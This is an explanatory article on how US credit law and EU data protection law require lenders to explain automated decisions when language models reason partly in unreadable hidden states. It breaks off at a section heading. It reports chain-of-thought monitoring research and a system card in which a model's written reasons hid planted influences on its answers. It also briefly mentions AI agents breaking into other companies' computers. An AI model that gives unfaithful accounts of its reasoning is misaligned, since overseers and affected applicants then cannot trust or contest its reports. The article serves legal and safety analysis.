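# Legal duties to explain automated decisions when AI reasoning is not written out as text

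## What the law asks to be explained, and where AI reasoning now happens

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or largely on its own, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. Many legal systems give the person affected some claim to know why. Legislators wrote many of these rules with human loan officers or fairly simple scoring formulas in mind, and the rules depend on somebody being able to find the reasons and write them down. That is harder when the system is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next) and part of its reasoning takes place in numbers that nobody can read.

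Three bodies of law matter most. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require a lender that refuses credit or worsens its terms to send an adverse action notice. The applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, meaning the main factors behind the decision. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Under US employment law, an employer generally owes a rejected candidate no explanation, but if the candidate brings a discrimination claim with some initial support, the employer must give a lawful reason and defend it.

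People use "explain" in two senses. An explanation of how a system works in general covers what data go in, what the developer trained the system to predict, and which inputs tend to raise or lower the result. An explanation of one decision covers why a particular applicant's file led to the result it did. A bank can have a complete technical description of its model and still not know why a particular application failed. It can also discover, by resubmitting that application with one figure altered, that the figure changed the result, while knowing almost nothing about how the model works internally.

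### How a language model reasons in text

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model runs its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes in long lists of numbers, called hidden states, does arithmetic on them, and passes new lists to the next layer. After the last layer, the model uses the last hidden state to choose a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

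The number of layers in a model limits how many calculations can build on one another before it produces the next token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, calls this limit the model's depth and notes that even the best current models can't solve a complex problem in one go. A model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate results, which become part of the input to the next pass, much as a person doing long division writes down what to carry. This intermediate text is called the chain of thought. A model that writes a thousand tokens of it can link a thousand passes, and any calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers allow has to go through written tokens.

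So the most demanding reasoning leaves a record, mostly in ordinary language. AI developers have come to rely on this. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour can work far better than watching a model's actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several competing laboratories, calls this kind of monitoring a unique opportunity for AI safety, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one.

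A model's written reasoning about a loan file appeals to lenders because the log might already contain the principal reasons for the decision. But the log is an incomplete record because it leaves out the arithmetic inside each pass through the model. The evidence is also mixed on whether the text in the log matches what drove the model's answer.

### How a model can reason without text

Latent reasoning is intermediate reasoning that happens in a model's hidden states and never becomes text. Every language model does some of it, since each pass through the layers is a calculation that the text doesn't show. Newer designs change how much a model can compute between one readable token and the next.

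A continuous-thought model can reason without writing out its steps. It feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, where an ordinary model would turn that state into a token. Researchers at Meta introduced the best-known version, Coconut, in 2024. A hidden state can be thousands of numbers, while a token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary, so far more information can pass from one step to the next, including several unfinished alternatives at once. After a number of these steps, the model goes back to producing words. The log would show only the question and the answer.

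A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, still writes tokens but does more computation before each one. A standard transformer passes its hidden states through its layers once per token, while a looped one sends them through the same layers several times. This gives the developer extra depth without a larger model to store and run. A Chinese-language explainer, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), reports a 2025 finding by Google researchers that a model with *k* layers, looped *L* times, nearly matched an ordinary model with *k* × *L* layers on many reasoning tasks. It also reports that in other work, a model with 3.5 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) performed like one with 50 billion once its core block had looped enough times.

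An ordinary model with *D* layers can do about *D* layers' worth of step-by-step calculation between readable tokens. A model that loops through the whole stack of layers *r* times can do about *r* × *D* layers' worth. A continuous-thought model that makes *m* passes before it writes anything can do about *m* × *D*, and *m* could be large.

Researchers call this quantity opaque serial depth. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe it loosely as the longest path through a model's computation that contains nothing a person can interpret. The last part of that definition matters a good deal, as their own case shows. DiffusionGemma is a Google DeepMind model that starts from a block of random tokens and revises the whole block over and over, passing numerical vectors as well as tokens from each revision to the next. If those vectors count as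 unreadable, the upper bound on the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma 4 model on which Google built it. (That assumes 48 revisions. In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which cuts the figure to about a third.)

The team then restricted what could pass between revisions to a few likely tokens at each position, and performance held up. If those tokens count as readable, the ratio drops from 28.6 to 1.1. When other models tried to work out facts about DiffusionGemma's behaviour from its written output, they did about as well as they did with Gemma 4. So a design with a lot of latent computation can be fairly readable. But Engels and colleagues attribute this result to particular choices of architecture and training, and say that future models could be much more opaque.

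### GPT-6 Astra

Latent reasoning became news on 1 September 2026, when the technology site The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. According to *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026), the technique covers only part of the model's architecture, but it means that some of the reasoning doesn't appear in natural language. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the method and take it further.

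Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within a day or so that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. By the arithmetic above, Astra therefore gets at most about twice as much calculation per token as GPT-4 had, however much it loops. GPT-4 couldn't do much in a single pass, so Hashim infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning, which seems right for hard problems. Pachocki did not deny that the model uses recurrence. He also warned, in a passage Reece (2026) quotes at length in *Astra*, that monitoring through the chain of thought is fragile and getting worse, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

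OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), lists among its main points that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here means how well an observer can infer what a model did, and why, from the material it leaves behind. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a stronger phrase from the documentation, "a substantial decrease".

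OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the release, gives the details. In the basic test, researchers give Astra a task and then ask a second model, called the monitor, a question about Astra's behaviour. Sometimes they plant something in the task, such as a hint, and the monitor has to judge whether it influenced the answer. In other tasks, the monitor has to identify the steps Astra took or predict a measurable property of the result. The researchers vary whether the monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or all of these. The monitor scores high only if it both detects what it is looking for when it is present and correctly reports when it is absent.

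Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains that omitted or understated the evidence the monitor needed, or chains that were empty or nearly empty. In two sets of tasks, the gap persisted even at longer lengths. In those tasks, the planted material shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of it. Yet in one of the two sets, which consisted of health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted material more often than Sol's did.

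A lender should probably worry more about the short and empty chains than about the looping. Deciding on a loan from two or three documents is a small task compared with the mathematics and programming for which developers build long chains of thought. A strong model might do it in very few written steps, or none, even if it would write pages of reasoning on a harder problem.

It isn't clear that the looped design caused the decline. Raschka (2026) examines the link in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. He concludes that no evidence connects the two, according to the summary that precedes 华尔街见闻's Chinese translation, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write out less reasoning. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than the related model Sol to reach similar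 performance, and nobody took that as a sign that Sol was harder to interpret.

OpenAI's later research partly supports both sides. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, tracks two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like. Reasoning without text improved when the base model had lower perplexity, meaning that it was better at predicting the next token after its initial training on text, and in some cases when the architecture changed. Reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end well, and training on text generated by other models could both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their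 chains of thought as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks every leading laboratory to publish its figures.

If that's right, a lender can't avoid the problem by choosing a model without loops, because every developer wants better prediction, and better prediction seems to bring silent reasoning with it. This is a trend, though, and written reasoning has not disappeared. Engels and colleagues still describe most frontier systems as models that reason in natural language, and Astra writes chains of thought too.

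Nearly all of this argument has been about catching AI agents that misbehave. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, frame the issue as accountability, but they too open with agents that broke into other companies' computers. The one reporting duty raised in the debate has the same focus. The 2025 paper that Pachocki co-authored recommended that developers evaluate and report monitorability, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that the EU's code of practice turns this into a filing to the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator. That filing concerns the model as a whole, so it wouldn't tell people why a bank turned them down.

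### Where lenders and employers use these models

Most credit scoring uses statistical models that never reasoned in text, so they have no chain of thought to lose. Lenders typically use either a scorecard, which adds and subtracts points for things like missed payments and length of credit history, or a large collection of decision trees whose outputs the system combines. For decades, lenders have had to work out the reasons for these models' scores, usually by calculating which inputs lowered the applicant's score most. This is simple with a scorecard, where the points nearly give the answer, but takes more work with thousands of trees, which can be analyzed in more than one defensible way.

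In lending, language models have mostly been used to support decisions rather than make them. The uses that banks and software vendors describe in public include extracting figures from documents, summarising files for human underwriters and drafting memos for credit committees. In experiments, researchers have also given mortgage applications to language models and recorded the models' recommendations. There is little public evidence that lenders let language models refuse applications on their own. Language models play a larger part in hiring decisions. Recruitment software vendors, including LinkedIn, sell assistants built on language models that search for candidates, compare CVs with a job description and help produce a shortlist.

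The line between assisting with a decision and making it is not firm. If a model summarises an applicant's letter and leaves out the sentence that explains a gap in her income, an underwriter who reads only the summary may refuse the loan because of the gap. Whoever writes the reasons for the refusal will have to know what the model left out.

### One loan application

A lender might use a language model to assess personal loans. An applicant sends six months of bank statements and a letter about a recent change of job. The statements show regular pay, then five weeks without any, then a slightly lower salary from a new employer. The letter explains the gap. The model reads both, reasons partly in hidden states, writes a line or two at most, and returns "decline".

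The result could have come from the gap in pay, the lower salary, or a remark in the letter about a probation period. It could also have come from something about the letter's English that tends to go with the writer's national origin, which the lender may not lawfully hold against her. The log doesn't show which of these produced the result, but the lender still has to give her an explanation.

What it can offer is a post-hoc reconstruction, an explanation that somebody works out after the decision. There are three ways to get one:

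- The lender can question the model, by giving it the file and the result and asking why it declined. The model will nearly always produce a fluent answer.
- Someone can examine the model's internal states, recording the hidden states from the decision and trying to translate them into something a person can follow.
- The lender can test inputs and outputs by running the application again with changes. If it removes the letter, or fills in the missing five weeks of pay, does the answer flip? Feature attribution belongs here, a family of methods that divide responsibility for the output among the inputs. So do counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

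The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, but another company often developed the model. A deployer that rents a model over the internet can query and test it, but usually can't see its hidden states unless the developer helps.

None of these methods is certain to give a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually produced the decision. A merely plausible account can look exactly the same on paper. Whether the law demands faithfulness, and how much of it, depends on what one takes a "reason" to be. There are roughly five views:

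- US credit law requires the factors that counted, so the lender must name the main things in the file that told against the applicant but need not describe how the model combined them.
- European data protection law entitles her to the procedure actually applied, which means an intelligible account of how the system used her data to reach this particular result.
- Employment law makes the question one of proof: an employer may say nothing at first, but if it can't show why its system rejected a candidate, it is in trouble once a discrimination claim arrives.
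- If a deployer cannot explain a system's decisions about people, it should not be free to use the system for those decisions at all.
- Fuller reasons are the wrong thing to ask for, and people would do better with notice that a machine was involved, a chance to correct their data, and a human being who looks at the case again.

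## Reasons as the factors that counted: US credit law

If a reason is simply a factor that counted against the applicant, it shouldn't matter whether the decision process produced any text. Lenders have given reasons of this kind for about fifty years, both for decisions by loan officers, who don't write down their thoughts as they go, and for decisions by scoring formulas, which involve no verbal reasoning.

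The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that now include race, religion, national origin, sex and age. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over most of the rule-writing under the Act in 2011, and its legal circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) reviews the purposes of that duty. A lender that knows it must explain its decisions is less likely to discriminate. Applicants learn what they might improve and can correct any mistake the lender relied on. Congress also hoped the notices would make lenders compete harder.

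### What the lender has to name

Under Regulation B, the Act's implementing rules, a lender can't explain a denial just by citing its internal standards or telling the applicant that she missed the qualifying score. It must notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving the information it normally considers. It can put the reasons in that notice or tell her that she may ask for them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account or refuses to raise a credit limit.

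Most of the detail is in the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The Act protects a lender that relies in good faith on an official interpretation, so the commentary carries more weight than ordinary guidance.

Its main requirement is that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

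The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". If the age of her car was a principal reason for the decision, the lender has to name it even if she can't see what a car has to do with repaying a loan.

A complete and lawful explanation can therefore be a few words long, such as "Length of employment; income", if those were the factors that counted. The rule does not require the lender to explain how it weighed them or to provide a log of the model's reasoning.

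The obvious complaint against the rule is that reasons this brief may not show applicants how to improve their chances. An applicant who reads "age of automobile" may not know whether her car is too old or too new. The notice is more useful for catching errors. If the lender gives unpaid debts as the reason and she has none, she knows what to dispute.

### One scorecard, two acceptable answers

A scorecard doesn't show which factors were the reasons for a refusal, so the lender has to work them out by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with a benchmark. The commentary says the lender can use the average points on each factor among applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, or among all applicants. In either case, the principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

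Suppose an applicant scores 20 for credit history, 30 for debt and 15 for time in her job, for a total of 65.

| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit history | 20 | 35 | 15 | 40 | 20 |
| Debt | 30 | 38 | 8 | 55 | 25 |
| Time in job | 15 | 28 | 13 | 30 | 15 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the woman did worst on credit history, then time in job, then debt. Compared with all applicants, she did worst on debt, then credit history, then time in job. A lender that gives two reasons would leave out debt under the first comparison and list it first under the second, and both notices would comply.

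The rankings differ because they use different benchmarks. People who barely pass tend to have a fair amount of debt themselves (they average 38 points, against 55 for everyone), so her debt doesn't look so bad compared with theirs.

A lender may also use any other method that gives results "substantially similar" to either of these, though the CFPB doesn't define the phrase. If this lender divided each shortfall by the average near the pass mark, time in job would come first at 46%, followed by credit history at 43% and debt at 21%. That also seems a reasonable way to rank the factors, but a lender might struggle to defend it because neither of the CFPB's methods puts time in job first.

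This supports the view that reasons are just the factors that counted. The CFPB accepts an honest comparison that the lender makes from outside the system, using averages that the lender can calculate while developing or using it. The CFPB doesn't assume that the system contains one true ranking of the factors.

But both methods start from the points the system actually gave each factor. The lender has some freedom in how it ranks the factors, but it knows whether debt entered the score and how much it contributed. That is already less true of decision-tree models, for which lenders often estimate each factor's contribution with attribution methods such as Shapley values.

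A named factor also does not have to be one that would have changed the result. The average scores of applicants near the pass mark add up to 101, so the pass mark is presumably around 100. If the applicant raised her credit history score to that group's average, she would have 80 points and the lender would still refuse her.

### Credit scores and the Fair Credit Reporting Act

Many lenders also use a score from a credit bureau, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act then requires additional disclosures. A lender that refuses credit partly or wholly because of a consumer report must identify the company that supplied the report. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. The lender must list these factors in order of importance, whereas Regulation B doesn't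 prescribe an order for the principal reasons.

The key factors explain an applicant's credit score, but the lender may have refused her for a different reason. A bureau might lower her score mainly because of high card balances, while the lender refuses her because she has just changed jobs. The CFPB therefore doesn't accept a list of key factors as a substitute for the lender's own reasons. The lender also can't just tell her that it obtained a credit report. If it refused her because the report showed overdue debts, it has to name the overdue debts as the reason.

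*Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) uses rental history to show that these duties depend on where the information came from. A lender that gets a tenant's payment record in a consumer report must name the supplier, and the tenant can dispute the record with that supplier, but there is no supplier to name if the tenant provides the record herself.

In the loan case, the applicant supplied both the bank statements and the letter. Unless the lender also pulled a credit report, the notice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act may be the only explanation that federal law requires the lender to give her.

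### Is a language model a scoring system?

Regulation B divides lending systems into two categories. A credit scoring system evaluates applicants mechanically, based on key attributes. To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", it must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, developed to assess creditworthiness, validated by accepted statistical methods, and periodically revalidated. Any system that fails these tests is "judgmental", which in practice has usually meant a loan officer reading a file. The Federal Reserve's parallel version, in the eCFR's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, makes the same distinction.

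Under the commentary's separate rule for judgmental systems, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the person making the decision actually reviewed.

A general-purpose language model that reads a file and returns "decline" is hard to classify, but it probably counts as a judgmental system by default. It is mechanical in that it runs on a computer, but nobody built it by comparing borrowers who repaid with borrowers who defaulted, and a two-page letter does not fit well as a key attribute. A lender that trained a model on its own past loans and validated the results would have a better argument that it has a scoring system.

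The classification also affects what the lender may take into account. A qualifying scoring system can use age as a predictor, as long as it doesn't count old age against anyone. In a judgmental system, the lender may consider age only to assess a relevant element of creditworthiness. A lender could therefore break the Act, regardless of what is in the notice, if its model works out an applicant's age from her bank statements and treats it as a general sign of risk.

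The rule for judgmental systems has an obvious gap when a model decides, since no human reviewed the record. Regulation B's definition of a "person" includes corporations, so one could perhaps treat the bank as the person making the decision and the model as its means of reviewing the file. That reading seems sensible, but it stretches wording that the drafters plainly wrote with a human underwriter in mind.

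The choice of category probably doesn't change the basic duty. The accuracy requirement covers factors "considered or scored", so a lender can't escape it by arguing that its model does neither in the ordinary sense. But if the model is a language model that reasons in hidden states, the lender loses the usual ways of checking which factors counted. With a scorecard, anyone who has the points can redo the arithmetic. A loan officer can tell her employer what she looked at, and a lawyer can question her under oath if the applicant sues.

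Lenders often combine credit scoring with an underwriter's judgment, and the CFPB then requires reasons from whichever part the applicant failed. If she fails the score, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If she passes the score but an underwriter rejects her, the reasons must come from the factors the underwriter reviewed, even if the scorecard covered the same facts. If her score falls in a gray band between passing and failing and an underwriter then rejects her, the reasons must come from both parts.

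This produces an odd result when an underwriter relies on a language model's summary that omits the letter's explanation of the gap in pay. "Gap in employment" is then an accurate reason, and the notice seems to comply, even though the application might have been approved with a more complete summary.

### What regulators have told lenders about AI

The CFPB's early remarks on machine learning were encouraging. In a July 2020 blog post, its officials stressed that the existing rules are flexible. A lender need not explain how a factor hurt an applicant or choose its reasons from a particular list. The officials thought this flexibility could suit AI models that rely on unintuitive relationships, provided that the lender knows the variables and the key reasons. That condition excludes the hard case, in which the lender lacks this knowledge.

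The CFPB's Circular 2022-03 dealt with lenders who don't know the key reasons for their decisions. The CFPB concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to validate those approximations, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

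A second circular, 2023-03, concerned the sample notices that come with Regulation B. The CFPB announced it on 19 September 2023 as guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI, according to a footnote in Lee's (2025) written testimony to a House panel. The sample notices contain checklists of common reasons, and a lender that uses them properly meets its duty, according to the copy of the regulation's Appendix C on CustomsMobile, a site that mirrors federal rules. In the circular, the CFPB warned lenders against simply choosing the closest reason on the list. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough. If a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of how she spent money, it would probably have to identify the behaviour, since "purchasing history" would be too general.

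Courts objected to careless use of the forms long before AI. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeals court ruled against a car-finance company that had told an applicant only that his credit references were insufficient.

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act, Regulation B and the commentary stayed in force, and applicants can still sue lenders under the Act. Those texts contain most of what was in the circulars. Under Appendix C, checking the closest listed factor is still not enough if the lender used a different one. Nothing in the Act or the regulation exempts complicated technology, so a model's complexity is no stronger a defence than it was before the withdrawal.

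The footnote on validation is more open to challenge, because no separate provision requires a lender to validate its explanation method. Any such duty now rests on an inference from the accuracy requirement. The inference is strong, though, because a lender that has never checked its explanations has little basis for calling them accurate.

Federal bank regulators have since issued guidance on AI and models, but it adds little on notices. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in revising guidance on managing the risks of models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin excludes generative AI, which includes language models, from the new guidance because the technology is novel and changing fast. The bulletin also rescinds the OCC's 1997 guidance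 on examining credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance. Regulators will not criticize banks for departing from the new guidance. The agencies plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's term for AI, taken from an executive order.) The framework covers credit decisions but creates no new expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks may classify their uses of AI by the possible consequences and the degree of human oversight rather than by technical sophistication. The framework isn't legally binding, but banks usually follow such guidance closely, according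 to Schroeder's Reuters report, *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026).

State regulators' guide for examiners covers generative AI systems that the federal model-risk guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

In November, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending, PYMNTS reported. For instance, a gap in employment might reflect maternity leave. A lender could accurately cite that gap in its notice and still have a discrimination problem, because the notice doesn't address whether the factors it lists should have counted.

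In 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked what explainability standards Congress or regulators should set. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, replied that federal law already requires financial institutions to explain adverse credit decisions, and urged that lenders be held to that duty (NCLC, 2026).

### The loan application under these rules

If the lender in the loan case can establish that the gap in pay and the lower salary were the factors that counted, it can easily give its reasons without a written chain of thought. It writes "gap in employment; income", and the applicant can reply that her letter explained the gap.

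It is difficult to establish which factors counted. A scorecard comes with a list of factors, each with its own points. The model has only a file, and the lender has to decide what in the file to treat as a factor. "Information in your bank statements" is surely too vague. A single payment on a single date is specific but may mean little by itself. "Employment", "gap in employment" and "five weeks without pay in the spring" fall between these extremes, and all three could describe the same thing. Regulation B requires specific reasons but does not say how finely the lender must divide the file, and that choice can change which factor ranks highest.

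The decision may also change only when two factors change together. Suppose the lender reruns the application with the missing pay filled in, then with the old salary restored, and the model declines both times. When the lender makes both changes at once, the model approves. Testing one factor at a time would have suggested that neither mattered, when either was enough to cause a denial. The CFPB's two methods avoid this problem on a simple scorecard, where the points for each factor don't depend on the others. If the lender discovers the combination, the rules let it name both factors without describing how they interact.

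A lender can also only test explanations it thinks of. If the letter's English affected the model's decision, but the lender examined only income, employment and debts, it would probably give one of those as the reason. The notice would look normal but be wrong, because it left out a principal reason. It would also hide conduct that the Act prohibits. A scorecard can discriminate through proxies too, but it can't score a letter's English unless someone assigned points for it.

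A model's decision may depend partly on information that isn't in the applicant's file. For example, the model might associate the new employer's name with layoffs because of something in its training data. The rule for judgmental systems ties the reasons to the applicant's record, which contains only the name. "Employer" would be true in a sense, but the commentary doesn't require the lender to explain why it mattered, and without that explanation the applicant wouldn't know what to do with the answer.

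The sample form has boxes for "length of employment", "temporary or irregular employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and any of them would look plausible on this file. If the remark about a probation period was the factor that counted, the closest box is probably "length of employment", but the lender can't tick it merely because it is close. The lender also can't call the application incomplete, because under the commentary that reason isn't available once the lender had enough information to make a decision.

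A lender can avoid most of these problems by not letting the model make the decision. The model could extract the monthly pay and the length of the gap for an ordinary scorecard or a fixed rule to use. Any automatic refusal would then rest on a specific fact, which the lender must name. How the model found the figures wouldn't matter as long as they were right. If it had misread a statement, the applicant would have a fair chance of noticing. But a scorecard with no points for letters can't take into account her explanation of the gap, and the lender was using a language model largely to read such letters.

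## Reasons as the procedure actually applied: European data protection law

A lender in the United States can often explain a refusal in a few words, such as "gap in employment; income", if those were the factors that counted. In the European Union, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person may require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. On this view, the lender must explain how it reached the decision, which takes more than a correct list of factors.

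Taken literally, this requirement is a problem for any lender whose model reasons in hidden states, because nobody can read the model's procedure in order to describe it. But in the same judgment the Court suggested that a much easier kind of explanation might be enough, and it's not obvious how to reconcile the two.

### What the regulation gives people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most of its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. In the loan case, the controller is the lender, even if it rents the model from another company.

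Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from a person must tell her if it makes automated decisions that Article 22 covers. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the possible consequences for her. Article 14 requires the same when the data come from somebody else, such as a credit bureau. Article 15 lets her request the information herself, including after a refusal.

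All three articles use nearly the same words, and this caused years of trouble. A lender has to give the Article 13 information when it collects the data, before it has decided anything, so it can only describe its system in general terms. If the phrase means the same thing in Article 15, an applicant who asks why the lender refused her might get that general description again.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

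That list doesn't mention an explanation, but recital 71, one of the numbered paragraphs in the regulation's preamble, does. It gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision, and its safeguards include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

### The argument over whether a right to explanation exists

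Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi set out the sceptical case in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of one decision, and explanations a company can give beforehand from those it can give only afterwards. They argued that Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision, so they can only concern the system in general. Article 15 repeats their wording and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which also suggests information given beforehand. The European Parliament had wanted the binding text to include an explanation among the safeguards, but the final version left it in the recital, which suggested that legislators had left it out of the binding text deliberately. The three scholars thought legislators should create a right to explanation but hadn't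 done so.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, arguing that Articles 13 to 15 already contained the right, regardless of the recital. In their view, information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, who probably has no technical training. It should also be enough for her to use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They doubted that explanations of systems and explanations of decisions were so separate, because someone who fully understands a deterministic system and knows its inputs can work out why it produced a particular result.

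The last point is strong for a scorecard but weak for a language model. An engineer with the whole model and the applicant's file could reproduce the refusal, perhaps exactly, and still not know what led to it. The argument from usefulness avoids this problem, because someone who needs to understand a decision in order to contest it needs that understanding however the system works.

### When a score or recommendation is itself the decision

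These rights mostly depend on Article 22, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A lender might therefore hope to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends.

The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and it argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court rejected that argument. Accepting it would have left her without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, wouldn't have had to.

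The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that some human involvement at the banks made no difference, because staff followed the scores in almost all cases.

The same reasoning should apply to a language model that recommends "decline" to an underwriter who nearly always agrees, or one that ranks job candidates for a manager who interviews only the top ten. It is less clear how much the person must rely on the model's output to meet the "strongly" test. A model that only summarises the file probably falls outside the ruling, because a summary doesn't recommend anything. The decision remains the underwriter's, even if the summary left out a sentence that would have changed it.

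### The €10 phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* began when a mobile operator refused to give a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. She complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain the logic involved. The bureau went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

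The bureau had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this didn't let her understand how the bureau had arrived at her score. The bureau sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the bureau had done enough, so CK went to court again.

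The Vienna court noticed that the information the bureau had given CK, including a score, showed a very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found her unable to pay €10 a month. The bureau therefore seemed to have explained a different calculation from the one used in her case.

An expert appointed by the court thought that CK needed at least the following:

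- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The bureau would also have to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this information EU law requires the bureau to disclose.

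#### How the Court reached its standard

The judges began by comparing the wording in several languages. "Meaningful" in the English text corresponds to terms closer to "useful" in Dutch and "relevant" in Romanian. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must be meaningful, useful and relevant. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech has "procedure" and the Polish has "principles", which is where the Court's phrase "procedure and principles" comes from. The judges seem to have chosen the phrase because it is broad. They did not have any particular technology in mind.

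The Court of Justice of the EU then considered the purpose of the right in Article 15. People need to understand the reasons for an automated decision before they can effectively contest it or give their point of view on it. The Court concluded that Article 15 gives a "genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced for the person asking.

This ruling mostly settles the 2017 dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The judges cited recital 71, but they found the right to an explanation in Article 15, so it didn't matter much that recitals aren't binding.

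#### What the explanation has to contain

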